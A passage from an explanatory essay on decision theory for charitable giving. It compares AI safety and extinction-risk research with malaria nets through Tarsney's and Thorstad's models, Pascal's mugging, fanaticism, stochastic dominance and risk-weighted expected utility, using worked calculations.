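3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ / r⁴

times as much as N. The two are equal when r is about 0.000135 a year, or one event in 7,400 years. That is more than 10,000 times the threshold for a civilisation that stays on Earth. The threshold hardly depends on when settlement starts, and Tarsney finds that a delay of 500 years lowers it only to 0.000133.

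| r, per year | L as a multiple of N, Earth only | L as a multiple of N, with settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 | 450 billion |

For r = 10⁻⁸ with settlement, Tarsney's manuscript gives 4.5 × 10¹¹ in a table but 4.4 × 10¹² in a later passage. His parameters produce the figure in the table.

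Because of the fourth power, halving r multiplies the value of L by 16. The effect weakens after 1.3 million years, when settlers reach the edge of the Milky Way and stars become much sparser. But L can beat N in far less time. At r = 10⁻⁵, L is worth 33,000 times as much as N, and nearly all of that value arrives within about a million years. Tarsney takes this as some reason to care more about the next thousands or millions of years than about the billions after them.

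### When both the rate and the model are uncertain

A donor doesn't have to pick one model and one rate. Tarsney looks for the smallest credences that a reasonable person could give to the cases that favour L. He suggests at least one in a thousand for settlement, assuming that humanity survives the next thousand years. If settlement happens, he again suggests at least one in a thousand for a rate of 10⁻⁶ a year or lower. Together these have a probability of one in a million, and in that case L is worth at least 47 million times as much as N:

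10⁻⁶ × 4.74 × 10⁷ ≈ 47

L is therefore worth at least 47 times as much as N overall, even if it achieves almost nothing in every other case. The lowest rates account for most of the average, as they do when funding may be interrupted at an unknown rate. L is worth more than N unless the joint credence is below about one in 47 million.

Tarsney also considers faster travel and civilisations that use the whole energy output of stars to run simulated minds, equivalent to 10²⁵ people per star. Small credences in these possibilities raise the minimum from 47 to 160 billion. One reviewer would have given them a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thought this overconfident but conceded that the judgement is partly subjective.

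The figure of 47 also depends on civilisation staying good for as long as it lasts. Tarsney points out that a civilisation could survive for a very long time while alternating between good and bad conditions, so that preserving it has an expected value close to zero. He doubts that the good and the bad would balance so exactly, but an approximate balance could also reverse this result. If 51% of future centuries were good and 49% were bad to the same degree, the net value would be 2% of what he assumes, and L would fall just below N.

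His models also help compare long-term projects with each other. A reform of institutions or values is easier to undo than the prevention of extinction, and a reform that fails now may succeed later. Nullifying events are therefore probably more frequent for reforms, which favours work on extinction risk.

### Why lasting danger lowers the value of survival

Advocates of L often stress how dangerous this century is. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that such danger can weaken their case, because a civilisation in constant danger probably won't last long even if it survives this century. He extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

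Let r now be the risk of extinction per century and v the value of one century of civilisation, and suppose both stay the same for ever. If humanity survives this century, it gains v, then another v with probability 1 − r, another with probability (1 − r)², and so on:

v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r

Research that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f lowers it from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of survival rises by fr. The gain is

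fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion does not depend on r. With a higher r, the cut prevents extinction more often, but the expected future that follows is shorter by the same factor. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only the value of one more century.

With 10 billion lives per century, L does more good than N if $1 million removes more than one fifty-millionth of this century's risk, whether that risk is 20% or 0.2%. So L can still be the better option. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value. He accepts that some projects may be worth funding for the sake of people alive today, and his argument does little to challenge that.

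If the absolute reduction Δ is fixed instead, the gain is Δv/r, so L is worth less when the risk is higher. With a Δ of 10⁻⁹, the second-lowest published estimate in the earlier table, L is worth 1,000 future lives if the risk is 1% in every century but only 50 if it is 20%. N is therefore the better choice in the more dangerous world.

The same reasoning weakens the correction to Hazem's calculation, which raised the risk to 25% but left the number of people at stake at 90 billion. If the risk were also 25% in every later century, far fewer people would probably exist in the future.

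Assuming that value grows from one century to the next helps L, but it helps least when the risk is high. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries at today's value.

| Growth in value per century | Risk 20% | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
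| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

The last row has the same kind of growth as the settlement model. Thorstad advises caution about assuming such growth, because demographers expect the population to shrink. Settlers would also have to keep expanding in every direction for many centuries, and they would have to start soon to make much difference at high levels of risk.

Research might also reduce the risk in later centuries. In Thorstad's model where every century has the same value, permanently cutting the risk per century from 20% to 18% is worth only five ninths of the value of one century. Few grants could plausibly achieve such a lasting reduction.

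### The time of perils

The usual reply is the time-of-perils hypothesis, which people often trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan. According to this hypothesis, humanity gained the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, and the risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thornley notes in *Summary: The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that Tarsney's constant rate is compatible with this hypothesis, because the rate applies only after the first thousand years.

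Suppose the risk is r for k centuries, including this one, and r′ in every century after that. A cut of f in this century's risk then gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᵏ] + fr(1 − r)ᵏ⁻¹ × v(1 − r′)/r′

The part before the plus sign is always worth less than one century. The part after it is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe period. This second part can be very large, but only if k is small and r′ is low.

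The figures below show the gain in future lives from the research, assuming a Δ of 10⁻⁹ and a 20% risk in each dangerous century. N saves 200 lives.

| Dangerous centuries | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 810 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 180 | 1,400 | 13,000 |
| 20 | 64 | 190 | 1,500 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 52 |

Thorstad's table uses a 10% cut and follows the same pattern. In one passage he gives the gain as 160 centuries when two dangerous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table give 16.

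He compares a long time of perils to facing a 20% chance of dying each day for a year. Someone who faced those odds only for a weekend should spend heavily on staying alive, but someone who faces them for a year will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad considers several reasons to expect a short time of perils and finds none convincing. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting more as a single community. But some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting them with everyone else would multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most twenty, which is far less than the hypothesis requires.

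Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model gives the hypothesis more detailed support. In the model, as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they move labour and research into safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. His main objection is that the risk in the model comes from consumption, while most of the danger people fear comes from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids could direct one towards Earth. Aschenbrenner's result also depends on societies spending the best possible amount on safety, which they have not done so far.

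Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six from all causes. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would stop an engineered disease or a hostile AI system that had already defeated everyone on Earth. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but they won't exist for millennia.

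*Space settlement and the time of perils*, a forum reply, argues that with enough settlements, humanity could have a long future even if only a minority of them survived. Some might cut off contact with other worlds or give up modern technology. This is a fair point about the distant future, and it supports the low rates in Tarsney's settlement model. It gives less support to the claim that the danger will end soon. In the table, if the danger lasts 20 centuries and the later risk is 0.1%, L is only about equal to N.

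The same reply notes that Thorstad leaves out AI. He mentions the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks, but says he can't deal with it in one paper. The omission matters a lot for research on AI risk, because if most of the danger comes from a single transition to advanced AI, a civilisation that survives it may already be much safer. Thorstad's assumption of constant risk is closer to the truth if each new generation of systems brings a similar danger.

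### How much credence the reply needs

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another forum reply, argues that a constant risk could be much lower than the 0.1% a year used by the economist Nicholas Stern. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. If rates of 0.1% and 0.01% a year are equally likely, civilisation lasts 5,500 years on average. A single rate of about 0.018% a year gives the same average, and it is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

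This helps L if Δ is the same at both rates. But if the research removes a fixed fraction of the risk, the gain is fv at either rate, so uncertainty about the level of a constant risk doesn't affect it. A donor who thinks this century is very dangerous can then count that danger in favour of L only if they also think the risk might fall later.

Even a small probability that the risk will later fall can be enough for L to match N. In the example with a Δ of 10⁻⁹, L is worth 50 future lives if a risk of 20% per century lasts forever, and about 8,000 if the risk falls to 0.1% per century after two centuries. L reaches N's 200 if the donor gives that fall a probability of 1.9%. If the risk would instead fall to 0.01%, a probability of 0.2% is enough.

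In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), an earlier version of his paper, Thorstad called the hypothesis "probably false". In the 2023 version, he calls the arguments for it inconclusive. His objections better support the later view. They show that nobody has established that the danger will be short, but they hardly justify 98% confidence that it won't be.

According to *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad argues in later work that leading models omit important parameters and so overstate the value of reducing extinction risk by many orders of magnitude. He again assumes that humanity is not in a time of perils. A donor who gives the time of perils hypothesis a 2% chance can't accept that assumption outright. Even if L is worth nothing in the other 98% of cases, its expected value is still one-fiftieth of its value under the hypothesis.

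## Results that rest on very small probabilities

A 2% credence was enough to keep L level with N in the last example, and one in a million was enough in Tarsney's settlement model. When these credences are multiplied by Δ, the chance that a grant leads to the outcome that justifies it can be tiny. Many people suspect that expected value is the wrong rule when a huge payoff has to make up for so small a chance.

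### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Suppose a stranger asks the donor for the $1 million and promises to save a quadrillion (10¹⁵) lives with it by magic. The donor thinks there is one chance in a trillion that this is true. The expected value is then 1,000 lives, five times that of N. If the donor lowers the chance to one in a quadrillion, the stranger can promise a thousand times as many lives, and the expected value is 1,000 again. The donor can keep the expected value from rising only by lowering the probability at least as fast as the promise grows.

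The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a story of this kind, "Pascal's Mugging", in 2009. Tarsney (2018) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that real donors can face the same problem. Bostrom has estimated that future civilisation might support 10⁵² lives. He argued that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives, though his inputs give 10³⁰. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the break-even Δ in the running example would be 2 × 10⁻⁵⁰. Tarsney thinks most people's intuition is that a donor may take such a long shot but doesn't have to.

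*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, however small, some finite payoff is large enough to make the gamble better than the sure good. The expected-value rule implies this whenever value has no upper limit. A donor can act on a chance of one in ten million without being a fanatic, as long as there is some lower probability at which they would refuse the gamble however large the payoff.

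### How much probability the donor would have to ignore

In his paper on longtermism, Tarsney suggests a rough test of how far a choice depends on very small probabilities. The donor lists each option's possible payoffs from worst to best, removes the worst ones up to a total probability μ and the best ones up to the same μ, and recalculates the expected values. The smallest μ that changes the ranking is the amount of probability the donor would have to ignore at each end of the list to reach a different choice.

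In the running example, with a mean Δ of 1.03 × 10⁻⁷, L has that chance of saving 8 billion lives and otherwise saves nobody. The ranking changes when

(1.03 × 10⁻⁷ − μ) × 8,000,000,000 = 200

μ = 7.8 × 10⁻⁸

so the donor would have to ignore about one chance in 13 million. Counting 10¹⁴ future lives raises μ only to about 10⁻⁷. It can't exceed Δ, because Δ is the whole of L's chance of making a difference.

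In Tarsney's first illustration, Δ has his pessimistic value of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and most of L's value also depends on unlikely conditions such as the settlement of other stars. A donor might then prefer N after ignoring a probability of only 10⁻¹⁸ or less. In his second, Δ is about 10⁻⁷ and each of those conditions is more likely than not, so the donor might have to ignore a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more to prefer N. He warns against taking either number too literally. The test also gives a tiny μ when two options are nearly tied, even if nothing about the choice is strange.

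### A chain of trades

The main argument for accepting fanaticism doesn't depend on the expected-value rule. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket would give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

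A shorter chain can start from N. Each trade doubles the number of lives and lowers the probability by a tenth of its current value.

| Trades made | Lives saved if it works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1 |
| 1 | 400 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 800 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 204,800 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.005 |
| 100 | 3 × 10³² | 0.00003 |
| 153 | 2 × 10⁴⁸ | 0.0000001 |

Each trade looks good on its own. If each option is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, then a one-in-ten-million chance of saving 2 × 10⁴⁸ people is better than saving 200 for certain. With larger payoffs, the same chain can continue down to any probability above zero.

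People who reject the conclusion get off at different places:

- A donor who ignores probabilities below one in 100,000 refuses the 110th trade, which lowers the chance from just above that threshold to just below it.
- A donor for whom the value of saving lives has an upper limit may refuse much earlier. If saving x lives is worth x/(x + 8 billion), which never reaches 1, the donor refuses the 29th trade, when the chance of success is still 5%.
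- A donor who rejects transitivity can accept every trade and still deny that the last option is better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas call theories that refuse a trade timid and theories that accept the whole chain reckless, and they think both are implausible. Wilkinson accepts the whole chain, but he concedes that refusing one trade might seem only a minor flaw in a theory, so he relies more on other arguments.

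### The costs of each answer

A timid theory implies that some changes that look like clear improvements are not improvements. Suppose such a theory implies that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number. Beckstead and Thomas start with the 10% chance and change it to a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the option is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, which the theory implies is no better than the original. On this theory, at least one of the changes was therefore not an improvement, although each risked a single life for an enormous gain.

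Another problem with thresholds is that a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives, if it falls just below the threshold, is no better than a very slightly larger chance, just above the threshold, of creating one. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either accept such jumps or let a ranking change when every payoff is multiplied by the same number. He finds such a change in ranking absurd when the payoffs are measured in moral value, since each extra unit is by definition worth the same.

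An upper limit on value also makes the choice depend on events that nobody can affect. Wilkinson's example is ancient Egypt. Suppose the formula x/(x + 8 billion) applies to all the good lives there have ever been, including those the donor saves. The break-even Δ for L would be 5 × 10⁻⁸ if there had been no other good lives, and 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ if there had been 100 billion others. A donor who puts Δ at 4 × 10⁻⁸ would then need to study ancient history, or distant galaxies, before choosing between malaria nets and research.

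The upper limit stops the number of future people from outweighing everything else. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, and no others counted, it raises the break-even value of Δ from 2 × 10⁻¹² under the ordinary rule to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. However, L is still the better option if Δ is 10⁻⁷.

Accepting fanaticism also has troubling implications. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under weak further assumptions, a reckless donor must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Wilkinson opens with a charity that studies how to run minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future, with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. A donor who chooses L over N because no probability is too small to count would have to choose that charity over L.

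Recklessness also conflicts with the principle that one option is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, so its expected value is infinite. Each possible payoff is finite, so someone who accepts recklessness would consider the gamble better than any of its outcomes and would want to give back whatever they won and play again.

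Intuition may not be a reliable guide to very small probabilities. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of error as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. People who treat a 1% chance as zero are probably not well placed to judge a chance of 10⁻¹⁸. But this only weakens the objection to fanaticism, and the infinite cases remain hard to accept.

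### What a threshold applies to

In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended the idea. Nick Smith argues that people can't calculate with unlimited precision, so any sensible rule must let them treat a probability close enough to zero as zero. Wilkinson replies that the cut-off would need a margin of error as well. If a donor may ignore anything below ε, then by the same argument they may ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything.

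A donor who has fixed a threshold still has to decide which events it applies to. N has only a one in 40 million chance of saving any given person, so a donor who applied a threshold of one in 100,000 to each person separately would count N as worth nothing. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by ranking outcomes by value and discounting only the extreme ones at each end. N keeps its value under this method because it saves 200 people, whoever they are.

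This repair doesn't settle how much of a joint effort to count at once. Suppose AI poses a 10% risk of catastrophe, and each $1 million of research lowers it by one in ten million, with no diminishing returns. Half a million such grants would lower the risk by 5 percentage points and save 400 million lives in expectation, compared with 100 million if the same money went to N. A single funder with $500 billion would choose the research under any sensible threshold, but half a million donors with $1 million each, using a threshold of one in 100,000, would all choose N.

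The donors could instead apply the threshold to the combined effect of everyone who funds the same work. That seems more reasonable, since the outcome depends on what they do together. It also distinguishes research from the mugging. A million payments to the stranger are no more likely to work than one, because they all depend on whether he is telling the truth. The outcomes of research grants are also partly linked, but if the field is useful at all, more research can reduce the risk further. But the donors must decide who belongs to the group, and a large enough group can put almost any project above the threshold.

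The result also depends on whether the donor looks at the difference the grant makes or at how the world turns out. Tarsney's test, as applied above, uses the difference. If the donor looks at how the world turns out instead, and P is 1%, the probability of catastrophe is 1% under N and 1% minus Δ under L. Ignoring the worst outcomes removes the same probability of catastrophe from both options, so the donor would have to ignore nearly the whole 1%, instead of one in 13 million, before preferring N.

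For a donor worried about the state of the world, then, the question is whether the catastrophe itself is too unlikely to matter. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* summarizes a working paper in which Petra Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities can protect people from Pascal's mugging without undermining longtermism. The arithmetic above suggests one way her claim could be true.

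### Many shots

Monton also argues that, because people live only once, they make too few decisions for gambles with tiny chances of success to average out. A person who cares how things actually turn out therefore has reason to decline them. Wilkinson accepts that this argument has some force for a person's own life, but he thinks it has less in ethics, because how the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and enough of their unlikely gambles will eventually succeed.

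Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* argues that when considering a long series of decisions as a whole, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. If that preference should guide each choice in the series, they should ignore risk in single decisions too.

The series has to be very long to help with L. If each grant had an independent chance of one in ten million of preventing a catastrophe, it would take about 7 million grants, costing $7 trillion, to have an even chance of at least one success. Grants aimed at the same catastrophe can't reach an even chance if P is 1%, because there is a 99% chance that there was nothing to prevent, however many grants are made. Funders who completely removed 20 unrelated risks of 1% each would have only an 18% chance of having prevented anything.

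A small chance can matter even if it can't be repeated. A healthy 30-year-old has less than a 0.1% chance of dying this year and can die only once, but cheap life insurance is still a sensible purchase for someone with a family. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because money is worth more to a family that has lost its income, while each life saved counts the same. The many-shots argument is a better reason to see each grant as part of a collective effort than to expect the gains to average out.

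### Stochastic dominance and background uncertainty

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney looks for a principle that doesn't need an arbitrary threshold. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. He proposes that a donor must reject dominated options and may otherwise choose freely.

Taken alone, neither L nor N dominates. N is certain to save at least one life, and only L can save more than 200. But a donor who cares about the total value in the world is also uncertain how much there is already, for instance in other galaxies. Let F(x) be the probability that this background value is no more than x, measured in lives. Choosing N adds 200 to it. Choosing L adds 8 billion with probability Δ. L dominates N if, for every x,

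F(x) − F(x − 200) ≤ Δ × [F(x) − F(x − 8,000,000,000)]

with a strict inequality for some x. The left side is the chance that N lifts the total past x, and the right side is the chance that L does. If the background is uncertain enough, it is very unlikely to lie within 200 lives of any given level, so N hardly ever makes the difference.

Suppose, for illustration, that the background distribution falls off exponentially on both sides, with a scale of S lives. When S is much larger than 200, the condition becomes approximately

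200 / S ≤ Δ × (1 − e^(−8,000,000,000/S))

With Δ at 1.03 × 10⁻⁷, L dominates once S reaches about 2 billion lives. As S grows without limit, the condition becomes 200 ≤ Δ × 8 billion, which is the expected-value rule. *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* calls the result paradoxical because the apparent gamble stochastically dominates the apparent guarantee.

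The same formula limits fanaticism. The bracket never exceeds 1, however large L's payoff is, so a donor is free to refuse the stranger's offer unless S, the donor's uncertainty, is at least 200/Δ. That minimum is 20 billion lives if the payoff has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and 2 × 10²⁰ lives if the probability is 10⁻¹⁸.

Tarsney thinks our background uncertainty is probably large enough that even someone who rejects fanaticism must fund work on existential risk when it has the higher expected value. But he calls such cases borderline, because other reasonable probability estimates could lead to the opposite conclusion. In the illustrative formula, switching between his two probability estimates changes how much background uncertainty is required by a factor of ten billion.

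The result depends on the shape of the background distribution as well as its width. If the background were normally distributed, L would never dominate N, because the probability of very bad worlds would fall too quickly. The result also requires the background to be independent of the grant's own payoff, but some of the largest uncertainties affect both. For example, if advanced civilisations tend to last a long time, there is probably more value in other galaxies and also more to gain by saving our own civilisation.

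*Infinite Ethics 101 (2022)* objects to replacing expected value entirely with dominance, because dominance leaves most pairs of options unranked, and suggests using it as a backup when expected values fail. The obligation to fund L is also odd, because it would disappear if the donor learned exactly how much value exists elsewhere, whatever the amount. This resembles Wilkinson's complaint that people who reject fanaticism may fail to rank options the way they already know they would after learning more.

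### Where AI safety research falls

The published values of Δ run from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵ per $1 million. L does better than N on present lives alone when Δ is above the break-even of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, but at lower values the case for L has to rest on more than present lives. To prefer N, a donor would have to ignore a probability of 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ if Todd's figure of 10⁻⁷ is right, or one between 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ if the microdoom estimates are. These probabilities are small, but they are at least ten billion times larger than the one in Tarsney's pessimistic illustration.

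Below the break-even, L comes out ahead only if future people are counted, and the result then depends on an even smaller probability. If Δ is 10⁻⁹ and the donor gives a 2% credence to a short time of perils followed by a long, safe future, the favourable case has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹¹. A donor may reasonably decline to act on a probability that small, especially when both Δ and the credence are guesses.

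AI safety research as a whole doesn't look much like Pascal's mugging. In the forecasts cited earlier, the chance of an AI catastrophe ranges from 0.38% to 5%, far above any threshold people normally defend for ignoring small probabilities, and the field could plausibly remove a noticeable share of that risk. A project is much closer to the mugging if its Δ is negligible and its case depends on 10²⁴ future lives, even if it is also called AI safety research.

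A donor who is unsure whether to accept fanaticism still faces the problems it raises. Beckstead and Thomas argue that someone who handles moral uncertainty by averaging across theories must be reckless if they give any credence to a reckless theory. A donor who is 99% confident that value has an upper limit would still follow a reckless theory with the remaining 1% credence once the stakes were large enough. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) examines possible ways to avoid this result, including bounded value, risk aversion and rescaling the theories before averaging them. The donor can avoid much of this problem by favouring projects with a believable Δ above one in 40 million, because the case for those doesn't need astronomical stakes.

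## Risk aversion

A research project with a believable Δ above one in 40 million will still almost certainly save nobody. Many donors count this against it and describe themselves as risk averse. Risk aversion is a preference for less spread-out payoffs when the probabilities are known. It can favour either L or N, depending on whether the donor is considering outcomes for the world or the effects of their own grant.

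### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Economists usually explain risk aversion by diminishing returns. A second $50,000 matters less to most people than the first, so they prefer $50,000 for certain to an even chance of $100,000 or nothing. That explanation doesn't work for lives if each life counts the same. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed an alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, under which people can give worse outcomes more weight simply because they are worse.

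To calculate it, put the possible outcomes in order from worst to best, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Start with the worst, since the donor is sure to get at least that much. Then add each improvement on the outcome below it, weighted by a function w of the probability of doing at least that well:

x₁ + w(P(at least x₂)) × (x₂ − x₁) + w(P(at least x₃)) × (x₃ − x₂) + …

The function w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. If w(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. If w(p) = p², an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of only 25%. A coin toss that saves either 100 people or nobody is then worth the same as saving 25 people for certain.

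### Steady benefit, insurance and lottery ticket

Buchak applies the theory to three charitable programmes with the same expected value. The world could end up in a very bad state worth −100 (such as nuclear war), a neutral state worth 0, or a very good state worth 100 (such as the settlement of other galaxies). A steady programme, such as distributing bednets, adds slightly more than 1 to the value of the neutral state. An insurance programme moves 0.01 of probability from the very bad state to the neutral one. A lottery-ticket programme moves 0.01 of probability from the neutral state to the very good one.

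Suppose the probabilities of the three states start at 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02. With w(p) = p², the values are:

No programme: −100 + (0.98² × 100) + (0.02² × 100) = −3.92

Steady benefit: −100 + (0.98² × 101.04) + (0.02² × 98.96) = −2.92

Insurance: −100 + (0.99² × 100) + (0.02² × 100) = −1.95

Lottery ticket: −100 + (0.98² × 100) + (0.03² × 100) = −3.87

For a risk-averse donor, the steady programme gains 1.00, insurance 1.97 and the lottery ticket 0.05. For a risk-seeking donor with w(p) = √p, the gains are 0.88, 0.50 and 3.18, which reverses the order. Neither donor ranks the steady programme first when the expected values are equal.

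Research that prevents catastrophes resembles insurance. In the running example, if the chance of catastrophe is 1% and w(p) = p², L's value roughly doubles, from 824 lives to 1,630. N's value stays at 200 lives because it saves 200 people in every case. The break-even Δ falls to one in 79 million.

This bonus is small compared with the disagreement about Δ, and it depends on catastrophe being unlikely. With the same w, a small reduction in risk is worth 2 × (1 − P) times its expected value, where P is the probability of catastrophe. If P is 50%, the bonus disappears. If P is 80%, L is worth only 40% of its expected value, because survival is then an unlikely good outcome and paying to make it more likely is like buying a lottery ticket.

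### Wanting one's own grant to matter

Other donors judge a grant by the difference it makes. To them, L looks very risky because it has about one chance in 10 million of saving 8 billion people and otherwise achieves nothing. The table compares the two ways of applying the same attitude to risk. N is worth 200 lives throughout.

| w(p) | Sure lives worth a coin toss for 100 | L, judged by the state of the world | L, judged by the difference made |
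|---|---|---|---|
| p | 50 | 824 | 824 |
| p^1.1 | 47 | 905 | 165 |
| p^1.5 | 35 | 1,230 | 0.26 |
| p² | 25 | 1,630 | 0.00008 |

A donor who would choose saving 47 lives for certain over a coin toss between saving 100 and saving none is only slightly risk averse. That much risk aversion is enough to put N ahead of L if it applies to the difference the donor makes, but it slightly strengthens the case for L if it applies to how the world turns out.

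Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) observe in *On the desire to make a difference* that people often cite risk aversion to explain why they fund poverty relief instead of work on extinction, but that this explanation works only if the risk they want to avoid is making no difference. The type of risk aversion also matters when donors compare helping humans with helping insects, which may not be sentient. According to Rethink Priorities, aversion to bad outcomes favours helping insects, because the suffering of trillions of them would be terrible, while aversion to making no difference favours helping humans.

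### Why this attitude can make the world worse

Greaves and colleagues argue that a purely benevolent person wants the world to be better, and that aversion to making no difference can conflict with this. In one of their examples, a coin toss affects how good the world will be. They don't specify the size of the extra benefit in option B, so the table uses 5.

| Option | World if heads | World if tails |
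|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 25 |

Option A always adds 10 to the value the world would otherwise have. Option B adds either 0 or 25, with equal chances. A donor who weights probabilities by w(p) = p² values B's addition at only 6.25, and so picks A. But the world's total value ends up at 10 or 20 with equal chances under A, and at 10 or 25 with equal chances under B, so B stochastically dominates A.

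This donor would choose A unless B's extra benefit exceeded 20. A footnote in the paper puts this threshold at 2.5 for someone whose utility is the square root of the difference made, but the arithmetic gives 20 in that case too.

The other main example involves two donors, Rio and Renzo. Each can choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The two risky projects depend on opposite conditions, so exactly one of them will succeed. If the harm is equivalent to half a life, each donor values the safe project at 1.5 lives and, with w(p) = p², the risky one at 1. Both therefore choose the safe project and together save the equivalent of three lives, although they would have been certain to save four if both had chosen the risky one.

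Ordinary benevolence can also produce bad joint results. Two friends who want to have lunch together may go to different restaurants because each guesses wrongly where the other will go. Greaves and colleagues reply that false beliefs or poor communication cause such failures. They prove that if everyone maximises the same expected value and agrees on the probabilities, nobody who expects the others to follow the best joint plan has a reason to depart from it. Rio and Renzo agree on all the facts, but no plan that avoids their loss is stable in this way. Greaves and colleagues concede that someone could still deny that results like these conflict with benevolence.

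These arguments show that a donor who prefers N only out of aversion to making no difference isn't purely concerned with how the world goes. They give weaker support to the claim that a donor must choose L over N, because neither option dominates the other unless the donor is very uncertain about how much value there is elsewhere.

Rio and Renzo could also avoid their loss by considering the difference they make together. Doing the same for catastrophe research wouldn't make the two points of view agree. In an earlier example, half a million grants together lowered a 10% risk of catastrophe to 5%, while the same money would have saved 100 million lives through N. With w(p) = p², donors who consider their joint difference value the research at 20 million lives and still choose N. Donors who consider the state of the world value it at 740 million. Pooling helps Rio and Renzo because one of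 their projects is bound to succeed, whereas none of the research grants makes a difference if no catastrophe was coming.

### Defences and repairs

One defence of risk aversion is that people want their lives to mean something. A donor who saves hundreds of children has achieved something significant, while one who funds research that changes nothing may feel the sacrifice was wasted. Greaves and colleagues accept that this explains the preference, but doubt that it makes sense for people who find meaning in benevolence itself, because such people should find more meaning in acting from actual benevolence. This reply is convincing for donors who say they want to do the most good, but less so for those who openly want something else as well.

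In *Better difference-making views*, St Jules (2024) is sympathetic to the attitude but rejects its usual form, which compares every option with a default such as doing nothing. Almost any action might backfire, so this comparison tends to favour inaction. It also discourages people from changing their plans. Suppose w(p) = p² and the default is the donor's current plan. If a donor already funds N, switching to L almost certainly loses 200 lives, and the small chance of a huge gain gets almost no weight, so the switch is worth about −200. If a donor already funds L, switching to N gains 200 lives but carries a small chance of losing 8 billion, so the switch is worth about −1,450. Both donors therefore keep their current plans, even though those plans are the only difference between them.

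St Jules suggests several repairs, including giving less than proportional weight to very large losses as well as very large gains. This removes the bias towards inaction and usually favours near-term work. Another repair is to treat each option as the default in turn and combine the results. In the running example, this would favour L, because switching away from L looks much worse than switching away from N. However, adding a third option can change how the first two compare. So even donors who agree that their own difference matters can reach opposite conclusions about L, depending on how they measure that difference.

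St Jules also mentions a practical defence of being averse to doing harm. People who try to maximise good outcomes may underestimate the value of cooperating and respecting social norms, so this aversion could improve their results. But it might be better to correct those mistakes directly.

### Twelve projects compared

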